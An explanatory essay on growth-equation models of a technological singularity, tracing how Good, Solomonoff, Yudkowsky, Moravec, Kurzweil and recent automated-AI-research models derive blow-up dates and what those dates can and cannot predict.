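# Can mathematical models of a technological singularity make predictions, or only set lower bounds on future computation?

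## What a growth model of a singularity says

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence becomes the main driver of technical progress. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and since 1985, when the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a model of it, computer scientists, physicists and economists have written equations for how fast the transition might happen. Most of these equations describe a feedback loop in which machines do research that produces better machines, which then do research faster. Under some assumptions, the quantity in the equation grows past every finite value before a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Some researchers use such a result to predict a date, some treat it as a lower bound on what will happen, and some think the exercise is worthless.

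### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the equations comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later authors often leave out this condition, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes it in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine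 within the twentieth century.

Good's argument does not imply that date, because it gives the order of events but not their speed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated the steps more precisely. If one machine exceeds its creator in intelligence by a certain margin, and each machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, enough repetitions lead to a machine far more intelligent than any human. This conclusion depends on an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

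The thesis may be false. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains keep halving, they never total more than about 21 percent. An explosion therefore requires more than machines improving machines. The return from each round of improvement must also be sustained, and a growth equation represents that return with a single number.

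### Three things called a singularity

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term, in three main groups. The first is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view, which traces one long trend through history. The second is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. The third, used by Vinge among others, is a prediction horizon, a point beyond which present knowledge is no guide to the future.

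These ideas are easy to confuse, and their bolder forms conflict. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who extends the present trend in computer speed to 2099, assuming it continues unchanged after smarter-than-human machines arrive. A believer in an intelligence explosion would object that progress must depart from the old trend once faster minds do the work, while someone who believes in a prediction horizon would reject any forecast for that year.

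Growth equations can describe accelerating change. They can also describe an intelligence explosion if the quantity in the equation is one that machines use to improve their successors. They can't describe a prediction horizon, because it has no rate of growth.

Sandberg's list also includes infinite progress in a finite time, though he remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He regretted that the word "singularity" had led critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and to dismiss it as unphysical. Good's argument doesn't require infinite progress, since improvement that stopped at a thousand times the human level would satisfy it.

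### The equation

Let A be the level of whatever is improving and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. The simplest equation that covers the interesting cases is

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the general pace. The growth exponent p sets how strongly the current level, A, affects the speed of further progress. Doubling A multiplies that speed by 2^p. Sandberg writes φ for this exponent, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI that improves AI, uses r.

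When p is 0, the speed doesn't depend on A, so A rises in a straight line. When p is one half, doubling A raises the speed by only 41 percent, so the percentage growth rate falls as A grows. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When p is 2, doubling A quadruples the speed, so the percentage rate doubles. In general, the percentage rate is kA^(p−1), which rises with A whenever p exceeds 1.

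The table shows a quantity that starts at 1. Its initial growth rate, g, is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a year, which would double the quantity every two years if it stayed constant.

| Growth exponent p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.81 | 2.21 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 2.34 | 3.77 | none (infinite at 5.8 years) |
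| 2 | 1.53 | 3.26 | 34 | none (infinite at 2.9 years) |

After one year the four cases are hard to tell apart. After ten, two of them have no value at all.

The blow-up date, at which A reaches infinity, takes a few lines to derive. A small gain dA takes a time dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to some higher level A gives

t = (A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (k(p−1))

If p is greater than 1, the term A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows. The whole climb to infinity then takes only a finite time, A₀^(1−p)/(k(p−1)). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which works out conditions under which runaway growth can and cannot happen, arrives at the same expression. The growth rate at the start is g = kA₀^(p−1), and substituting it leaves

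blow-up date = 1/((p−1)g)

With a two-year doubling time and p = 2, this is 1/0.35, or about 2.9 years after the start. The total is finite because each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. The first takes 1.44 years, less than two because the growth rate is already rising, and the next three take 0.72, 0.36 and 0.18 years. Continued forever, the series adds up to about 2.9 years.

The formula has only two inputs, g and the exponent p. An observer can measure g at the start, at least in principle. The exponent is harder to measure, and the date depends on how far it is above 1. The wait is about 14 years at p = 1.2, 29 years at 1.1, and close to 290 years at 1.01. If p is 1 or less, there is no blow-up date.

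Much also depends on modelling the speed of progress as a power of A. With a pure power, super-exponential growth always has a blow-up date, but this does not hold for feedback in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a speed of progress proportional to A times its logarithm. The percentage growth rate then rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, but A never reaches infinity at a finite date. If the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity at a finite date again. As above, the test is whether the times taken by all the small gains add up to a finite total.

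### What to make of the infinity

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects a real quantity to become infinite, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field does. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a paper on the timing of such blow-ups, reports that the researchers behind one recent model of automated AI research take the infinity as the point where their model breaks down.

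In 2007, the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen drew a harsher conclusion from the same equation. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite time in the past. An exponent above 1 violates the first requirement and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both. Sandberg replied that a simplified model doesn't need to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as marking the limits of the theories.

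Sandberg has the stronger argument. Exponential curves describe the early growth of many populations that later level off, and the levelling-off doesn't count against the early fit. A curve with p = 2 could likewise be useful over a large range of A, even if growth later stopped following it.

How useful the blow-up date is depends on p. In the example with p = 2, A reaches a hundred times its starting level about ten days before the blow-up, and a thousand times about one day before. A ceiling anywhere in that range would hardly change the date of the dramatic growth. With p = 1.1, A reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 14 years, and the blow-up comes about 14 years later, so the blow-up date is a poor guide to when the thousandfold rise happens.

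### Four readings of a model's output

If a model yields a figure of 2.9 years, people may interpret it in at least four ways, often as different quantities.

One way to read the model is as a dated forecast, which needs a starting point that has already passed and measured values of g and p. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. The curve solves the equation for p = 2, and they dated its infinity to Friday, 13 November 2026, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette put the critical time for population and economic growth at 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as a change to a qualitatively new regime, so a dated forecast need not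 be a forecast of infinity.

Dated forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence have usually been based on measurements of computing speed. Vinge, for example, relied on the steady progress of hardware when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Such a forecast requires a separate assumption that faster hardware will lead to greater intelligence. Chalmers does not count a machine as more intelligent merely because it runs faster, and he holds that an explosion in speed could happen without an explosion in intelligence, or the reverse.

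A conditional forecast predicts how long something will take after an event, without saying when the event will happen. Solomonoff measures time from when machines come close to human ability at solving problems. In the recent models, the starting point is when AI can do AI research as well as people, and the quantity that grows is software efficiency, the amount of cognitive work a system does with a given amount of computing. Efficiency multiplied by the amount of computing gives the total supply of AI labour, so doubling efficiency in effect doubles the number of machine researchers. The 2.9 years would then be counted from when AI takes over the research. Such a forecast can be correct even if the takeover is decades away, but nobody can test it directly until the takeover happens.

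Other authors treat the curve as a lower bound on the real quantity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* makes this claim exact with a standard result, the comparison principle. If the real quantity starts at or above the model's starting level, and always grows at least as fast as the model would at the same level, then it never falls below the model's curve. The curve therefore also gives the latest date by which the real quantity will reach any given level.

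The quantity here may be total computation, which depends on both the number of machines and the speed of each. Adding machines can raise the total without making any of them faster, so a lower bound on total computation is a weaker claim than a lower bound on speed, and weaker still as a claim about intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the software-efficiency model "something of a lower bound" because the model leaves out the gains from machines doing research that makes them more intelligent. But the model may also omit obstacles, which push the real curve down. Under the comparison principle, the bound holds only if the real growth rate keeps up with the model's after both the omitted gains and the omitted obstacles have had their effect. Real computation is finite, so if the model's curve goes to infinity at some date, the conditions for the bound must fail before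 then.

On the most modest reading, a growth model shows what its assumptions imply. An exponent of 1.1 produces a blow-up date and an exponent of 0.9 does not, which is a mathematical fact whatever machines turn out to do. Sandberg defends the models mainly on this ground. He warns against taking them too literally and suggests that their predictions may matter less than what they show about how the outcome depends on the assumptions.

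This reading suits intelligence best, because there is no agreed scale for it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess programs as an example. They have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Taking the logarithm changes the shape of the growth but not the date of any blow-up, since a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. Other changes of scale replace the infinity with a finite value. For example, if a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite on a certain date, its rate of correct answers reaches 100 percent on that date.

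## Forecasts built on faster computers

The first people to express Good's argument in equations started from hardware. Computers had been getting cheaper and faster at a steady rate for decades while people alone improved them. Ray Solomonoff, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec each worked out how that rate would change if computers did some or all of the work. All three derived an infinity on a finite date, with qualifications that later summaries tend to omit.

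### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out seven milestones and estimated the gaps between them.

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study group, the start of modern AI research | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
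| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | The same as C |
| E | A machine with near-human problem-solving ability in certain fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
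| G | A machine with many times that capacity | From the equations below |

He regarded B as the bottleneck because too few people worked on theory, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs that rely on many facts about one narrow field) was drawing graduate students into industry. He didn't add up the intervals, but with his likelier range for B, and three years for "a few", Milestone E falls between 1995 and 2023. With the full range, it could come as late as 2048.

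### Solomonoff's equations

After Milestone E, cost becomes the main issue. Training the first intelligent machine is very expensive, but its owners can cheaply copy its memory into a second machine. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that the cost would halve about every four years. Since at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, he took ten thousand machines as equivalent to the whole community. Those machines would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985. Ten halvings over forty years would cut the cost roughly a thousandfold, to 100 million dollars in 2025, which is where his calculation starts.

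Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI computers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation covers purchases: the community grows by whatever computing power the money buys. In the second, which covers research, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. If c stayed at 1, x would double every four years as before, so A must be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. If c were 2, x would double every two years.

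To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide the first by it. This gives c dc = (R/A) dx. Integrating from c = 1 and x = 1 gives Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and since Rx is dc/dt,

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c the squared term dominates, and the equation reduces to the growth equation with p = 2. The solution has a blow-up date for any positive R.

| R | Spending per year | Time to infinity, according to Solomonoff |
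|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 years |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 years |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 years |

Solving the equation again gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are slightly too high, but not by enough to matter. Even cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Ordinary research makes computing ten times cheaper every 13 years, so cutting the budget tenfold delays the infinity by at most 13 years.

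Solomonoff chose ten million dollars a year, which puts the infinity about 11 years after 2025, in 2036. He didn't believe in the infinity itself, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He claimed instead that growth would reach a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years, and he identified that with Milestone G. It would be like receiving relativity, the car, the aeroplane, nuclear power and the computer in a single year.

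Under his equation, machines match the human community after 5.3 years. The combined community reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the equation reaches infinity. His forecast would therefore still hold if the community's growth were limited to any size above a hundred times the original.

The hardware requirements are much steeper. For c to reach 100, the formula for Rx requires computing to become about 8,700 times cheaper in those 11 years, on top of the thousandfold fall before 2025, for a total fall of almost seven orders of magnitude from 1985. Solomonoff recognized that his result depended on this. Past progress had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He thought the technologies then in view could deliver several more orders of magnitude, but admitted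 that for anything beyond them he had only faith based on past performance.

In his afterthoughts, he revised two of his inputs. He might have put the cost of a brain-equivalent machine too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At four years per halving, that alone would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he had probably overestimated, by at least as much, the size of machine needed to match the community. Human scientists communicate mainly in words, whereas the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to each other's contents. Multiplying a machine's capacity by n should therefore multiply its scientific output by much more than n.

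Chalmers later introduced the term "speed explosion" for a design cycle that keeps getting faster because faster processors make faster designers of processors. He credited the argument to Solomonoff and added in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed what might be called a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The second term fits the equations better because they measure the community's total capacity, in which ten machines count the same as one machine that runs ten times as fast.

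### Yudkowsky's doublings

Yudkowsky's version is about speed alone. It appeared in 1996 in his web essay *Staring into the Singularity*, and Yudkowsky (1996) repeated it in a few lines to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. Computer power doubles every two years. People do the research, so it also doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Now suppose that the researchers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling after they reach human equivalence takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they fit two subjective years into one calendar year, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

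2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The same assumption can also be written as a growth equation. Let s be the researchers' speed relative to people. In a short time dt they do s dt of subjective work, and their speed grows at a rate of (ln 2)/2 per subjective year. Therefore

ds/dt = ((ln 2)/2) s²

This is the earlier example with p = 2, which reaches infinity after 2/(ln 2), or 2.9, years.

The two answers differ because in the sum, researchers work at the old speed until a full doubling is ready, while in the equation they benefit from every small gain immediately. Changing the size of the steps in the sum changes the date, even though speed still doubles for every two subjective years of work.

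| Speed gain per generation | Time for the first generation | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4 times | 4 years | 5.3 years |
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 7.4 years |

Yudkowsky was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to do it. Yudkowsky answered that "recursive Moore's Law" is enough to keep ahead of a task's difficulty, however it scales, even without greater intelligence. (Moore's law here means the steady doubling of computer power.) Hanson (1996) responded the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the claim of a doubling every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument.

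Hanson was right to press the second point, because Yudkowsky's result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Since the researchers are twice as fast each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after 8 years instead of 4. If the work itself doubles each time, every doubling takes two calendar years, so growth is only exponential and never reaches infinity.

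Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He said that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. He also called the projection pessimistic, because it left out any gain in intelligence.

The essay did give a date, however, which was 2021. In a passage quoted in Laurel Papworth's blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), Yudkowsky based it on then-current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Some readers calculated earlier dates. Starting from March 2001, one reader repeatedly halved the 18-month doubling time and found that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the doublings were "a metaphor, not a projection"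 and would begin only once human-equivalent AI researchers existed.

Chalmers doubted that hardware trends could be used to predict when those researchers will exist. He thought the biggest obstacle to AI was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. But he also showed how much speed could add once such machines exist. If every two subjective years of work produced a machine 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would double about every 15 years at a constant speed. If each machine were also twice as fast as its predecessor, an infinite number of generations would fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

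### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, added a variable for knowledge. He called the world's knowledge W and the memory and speed of computers V, and assumed that

V = exp(W)

Each equal addition to knowledge then multiplies computing power by the same factor because, he argued, independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, combining an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation and a chip design that gets twice the computation from the same number of gates makes a computer four times as useful.

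In the past, people added to knowledge at a steady pace. With suitable units, dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, and discover things in proportion to their speed, then

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Rearranging gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating, with time measured so that the infinity falls at t = 0, gives −exp(−W) = t. Hence

W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t

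for times before zero. Since V = exp(W), its rate of increase is V times dW/dt, which is V². Apart from the units, this is the continuous form of Yudkowsky's model.

Moravec thought it most realistic to let people keep working at their steady pace while machines gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution is

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Machines contribute as much as people when V = 1, at t = −ln 2. In these units, Moore's law doubles V every ln 2, so V becomes infinite exactly one ordinary doubling time after machines match people's contribution. If that doubling time is two years, V becomes infinite two years after that point, compared with 2.9 years for machines working alone from the same level and 4 years for Yudkowsky's sum. Six years before V becomes infinite, it is only 14 percent above ordinary Moore's law.

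After solving the equations, Moravec criticized their main assumption, V = exp(W). He called it "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. Searching through a growing body of knowledge may also take more and more computation. He tried weaker assumptions and found that the model still reached infinity in a finite time, but later, even if V grew only as exp(√W) or exp(W^(1/4)). Starting from W = 0 with machines doing all the research, it reaches infinity after 1 unit of time with exp(W), after 2 with exp(√W) and after 24 with exp(W^(1/4)). Growth became exponential only when he reduced the relation to V = W.

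To his surprise, V = W² was already enough to make W infinite in a finite time. He interpreted this case as one where the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so their total power grows as knowledge squared. With people still contributing, dW/dt = 1 + W², and the solution is W = tan(t), which starts at zero and goes to infinity at t = π/2. Machines contribute as much as people at t = π/4, halfway to that point.

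He couldn't solve the cases between V = W and V = W² at the time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, dealt with them by writing the growth exponent as (n+1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1

The solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 corresponds to n = 1, and an exponent of 1.1 to n = 10. As n increases, x becomes infinite later, and in the limit the solution becomes exp(t), ordinary exponential growth.

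He also solved the logarithmic case, in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

To solve this, let L = 1 + log x. The rate of increase of log x is (dx/dt)/x, which here equals L. So dL/dt = L, which means L = exp(t) and

x = exp(exp(t) − 1)

This is double exponential growth, in which the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially. Raising the factor 1 + log x to any power above 1 makes the quantity infinite at a finite time again, and with the power (n+1)/n that time is t = n. When Moravec instead multiplied by a further factor of 1 + log(1 + log x), he got triple exponential growth, again with no infinity, and he could add more factors in the same way.

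The table compares three of these curves. All start at 1 with the same initial growth rate.

| Time | Exponential | Exponent 1.1 (infinite at t = 10) | Double exponential (never infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 595 |
| 3 | 20 | 35 | 190 million |
| 4 | 55 | 165 | 1.9 × 10²³ |

The curve that never becomes infinite is far higher than the one that does, and stays higher until an immeasurably short time before t = 10. So whether an equation has a blow-up date can be a poor guide to how fast things will change at any level that matters.

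### The exchange with Kurzweil

Moravec discussed his equations with Kurzweil and Vinge. Kurzweil preferred double exponential growth and suggested that the empirical data might be enough to justify it. Sandberg quotes him as arguing that an exponent above 1 is hard to justify on theoretical grounds. Kurzweil's example was the value of a network. If the number of users, n, doubles, the network serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of n. The total value is therefore n log n, much lower than the n² of Metcalfe's law. If knowledge grows at a rate like n log n, the result is double exponential growth, as in Moravec's logarithmic equation, while a rate like n² gives the p = 2 equation, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

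Kurzweil had also derived double exponential growth in a different way. In his equations, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. He then added the resources that society devotes to computing and assumed that these grow exponentially too. The growth rate of knowledge therefore rises exponentially, and knowledge grows as a double exponential.

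Sandberg questioned the last assumption. Resources for computing come from an economy that presumably benefits from knowledge, so it is unclear why they should follow a fixed exponential regardless of how much people know. He argued that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would bring back the infinity. This is slightly too strong, because Moravec's x(1 + log x) contains logarithmic feedback and never becomes infinite. But Sandberg is right if resources grow as any positive power of knowledge, however small, because the exponent then exceeds 1. Kurzweil's equations avoid an infinity because they omit this feedback, and he gave no reason to think it is absent or only logarithmic.

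Kurzweil's other reason for tentatively ruling out anything faster was that infinite information is unlikely. This is a weak reason for rejecting an equation, as it was when Hakenes and Irmen relied on it.

Another difference is that Moravec's equations change form once AI does the research, from dW/dt = 1 to dW/dt = V, while Kurzweil's apply the same feedback throughout. Moravec has the better case here, at least for computers. If researchers cause hardware to improve, the rate of improvement should change when they become thousands of times faster or more numerous.

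### The case for forecasting from these models

Papworth quoted Yudkowsky's doublings alongside a joke about Elvis impersonators. The number of impersonators had risen from 170 to 85,000, and at that rate they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke works because its forecast is only a curve fitted to past figures, and nothing about Elvis impersonators causes more of them to appear in proportion to their number.

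Unlike this, the hardware models include a cause. Researchers make computers better, and at some point computers can be researchers. Someone who accepts both statements has a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards, even if every past measurement lies exactly on an exponential. A curve fitted to those measurements could not provide that reason. The argument also explains why progress should speed up once computers can be researchers, and not before. The reader who expected the curve to go vertical in March 2004 extrapolated the doublings without considering this cause.

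The models also rest on few assumptions, each simple enough to examine separately. Yudkowsky's model requires AI systems that can do the research, a fixed amount of work per doubling, and a design process that speeds up along with the researchers. Anyone who rejects the four-year figure should be able to identify which of these is false, as Hanson did within a day. Sandberg reports the researcher Hamacher's complaint that the equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil are too coarse because they ignore competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. Adding those would make the models more realistic but would also add quantities that nobody has measured.

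A forecaster can also weaken an assumption and check how much of the conclusion still holds. Moravec began with a relation he thought too optimistic, and found that a far weaker one also led to infinity at a finite date. The date changed a lot, but growth remained faster than exponential. That finding is more useful than the date to someone deciding whether to take the possibility of a singularity seriously.

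These forecasts are conditional, so a mistake about when the explosion starts need not make the estimate of its length wrong. Solomonoff allowed 1 to 50 years for a general theory of problem solving, a far wider range than his equations give for what follows. In his afterthoughts he corrected his estimate of what a brain-equivalent computer costs, and he could work out how far this moved the starting date without changing either equation.

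## Forecasts built on automated AI research

Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec mainly modelled computers that get faster or cheaper. In most of the recent models, the computers stay fixed and AI systems improve the software that runs on them. A better algorithm can double the number of AI systems doing research in a data centre without anyone designing a chip or building a factory, so progress could speed up much faster than it would through better hardware. The recent models also assume that research gets harder as it goes on, which Yudkowsky's doublings left out. Some of them forecast only what happens once AI does all the research, while others also estimate when AI will reach that point.

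### Jones's equation

The starting point is an equation from economics. Over the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant, which suggests that each further advance took more work. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that fits this pattern. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

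Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only 52 percent more, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). The rate falls by 16 percent if β is 0.25 and by half if β is 1.

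With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1−β, which is below 1 for any positive β, so human researchers can't sustain even exponential growth unless their numbers keep rising. If their numbers grow at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A stays constant only when A^β grows as fast as L^λ, so A must grow at (λ/β)n. Cumulative research effort also grows at rate n, so each doubling of it brings λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the research returns, r.

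To apply the equation to AI, let A be software efficiency and let AI systems replace the researchers. If C is the amount of computing, their total labour is

L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β

The λ in the exponent comes from the feedback, because better software supplies more researchers. Jones's version has no such term unless the human population grows with technology.

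### Research returns and the growth exponent

Growth accelerates towards a blow-up date if p is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. That is also the condition for r to be above 1. The two measures cross 1 together but otherwise differ, and the link between them is

p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

The table shows how far apart they can be. In each case, software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in a month if sustained.

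| Research returns r | p if λ = 1 | Blow-up date | p if λ = 0.3 | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | none | 0.87 | none |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 8.7 months | 1.05 | 29 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.9 months | 1.15 | 9.6 months |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.2 months | 1.2 | 7.2 months |

Knowing r is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. That also requires λ.

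The formula also keeps p below 2, because λ is at most 1 and β is positive. Yudkowsky's doublings have p = 2, the extreme case where λ = 1 and β = 0. The recent models are therefore milder than his, even when they lead to an explosion.

r is useful in practice because people can estimate it before AI does any of the research, by comparing growth in the number of human researchers with growth in software efficiency. The estimates vary widely and may not settle the question.

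### When progress speeds up or fizzles out

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) applied this reasoning to AI systems that can do every task in AI research and development. They asked what would happen if such systems existed and the world's stock of computing hardware stopped growing.

Eth and Davidson expected an initial jump in the speed of software progress. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the computers used for training could then run many copies. They estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for a leading system in 2025, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. However, the first systems able to do all the research might be much less efficient. If a system needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's,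 ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. As a ballpark figure, Eth and Davidson suggested that the doubling time of software efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two months.

What happens next depends on r. In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

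If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the model reaches infinity after eight months. The sum is the same as for Yudkowsky's doublings when the work grows by half each time, but in months. The threshold is again work that doubles each time. Tripling the work corresponds to research returns of r = 0.63, and multiplying it by 1.5 corresponds to r = 1.7.

Eth and Davidson also calculated how long later doublings would take for different values of r, assuming that the first took a month and that no effort was duplicated (λ = 1). With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows, the total improvement is about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they thought might be similar to the yearly gain in the most capable systems of the time from software, hardware and spending together. With r = 3, the next four take 19,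 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings after the first month would take 51 days in total.

Even a fizzle could therefore bring a year of fast change, at a time when AI can already do its own research. So r = 1 is not a clear line between safe and dangerous.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r, after allowing for the fixed supply of computing, was roughly 0.5 to 2. They judged an explosion "at least decently likely" but gave no numerical probability. Their conclusion applies if AI companies keep pursuing their own short-term interests and nobody coordinates to slow progress. They added that r can't stay above 1 forever, because it must fall to zero when software reaches its physical limits. The sooner AI automates the research, the further software probably is from those limits, and the more likely r is to still be above 1.

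### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put probabilities on the answer. They made two changes to the equation. First, research needs computing for experiments as well as labour, so they replaced L with

L^α C^(1−α)

where α is the share of progress due to labour. With C fixed, doubling the labour now multiplies the research input by only 2^α. The product λα takes the place of λ throughout, giving r = λα/β and p = 1 + λα − β. (Davidson and Houlden use the letter p for λα, which is not the growth exponent.) Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 1.2 and the growth exponent is only 1.05.

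The other change is a ceiling on how good software can get. Each time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

In the median case, software that had recently doubled every three months would at first double about every 11 days. The equation would reach infinity after about 11 months without a ceiling, but the ceiling stops progress from accelerating after about five months.

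Each run of the simulation draws its four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Research returns, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

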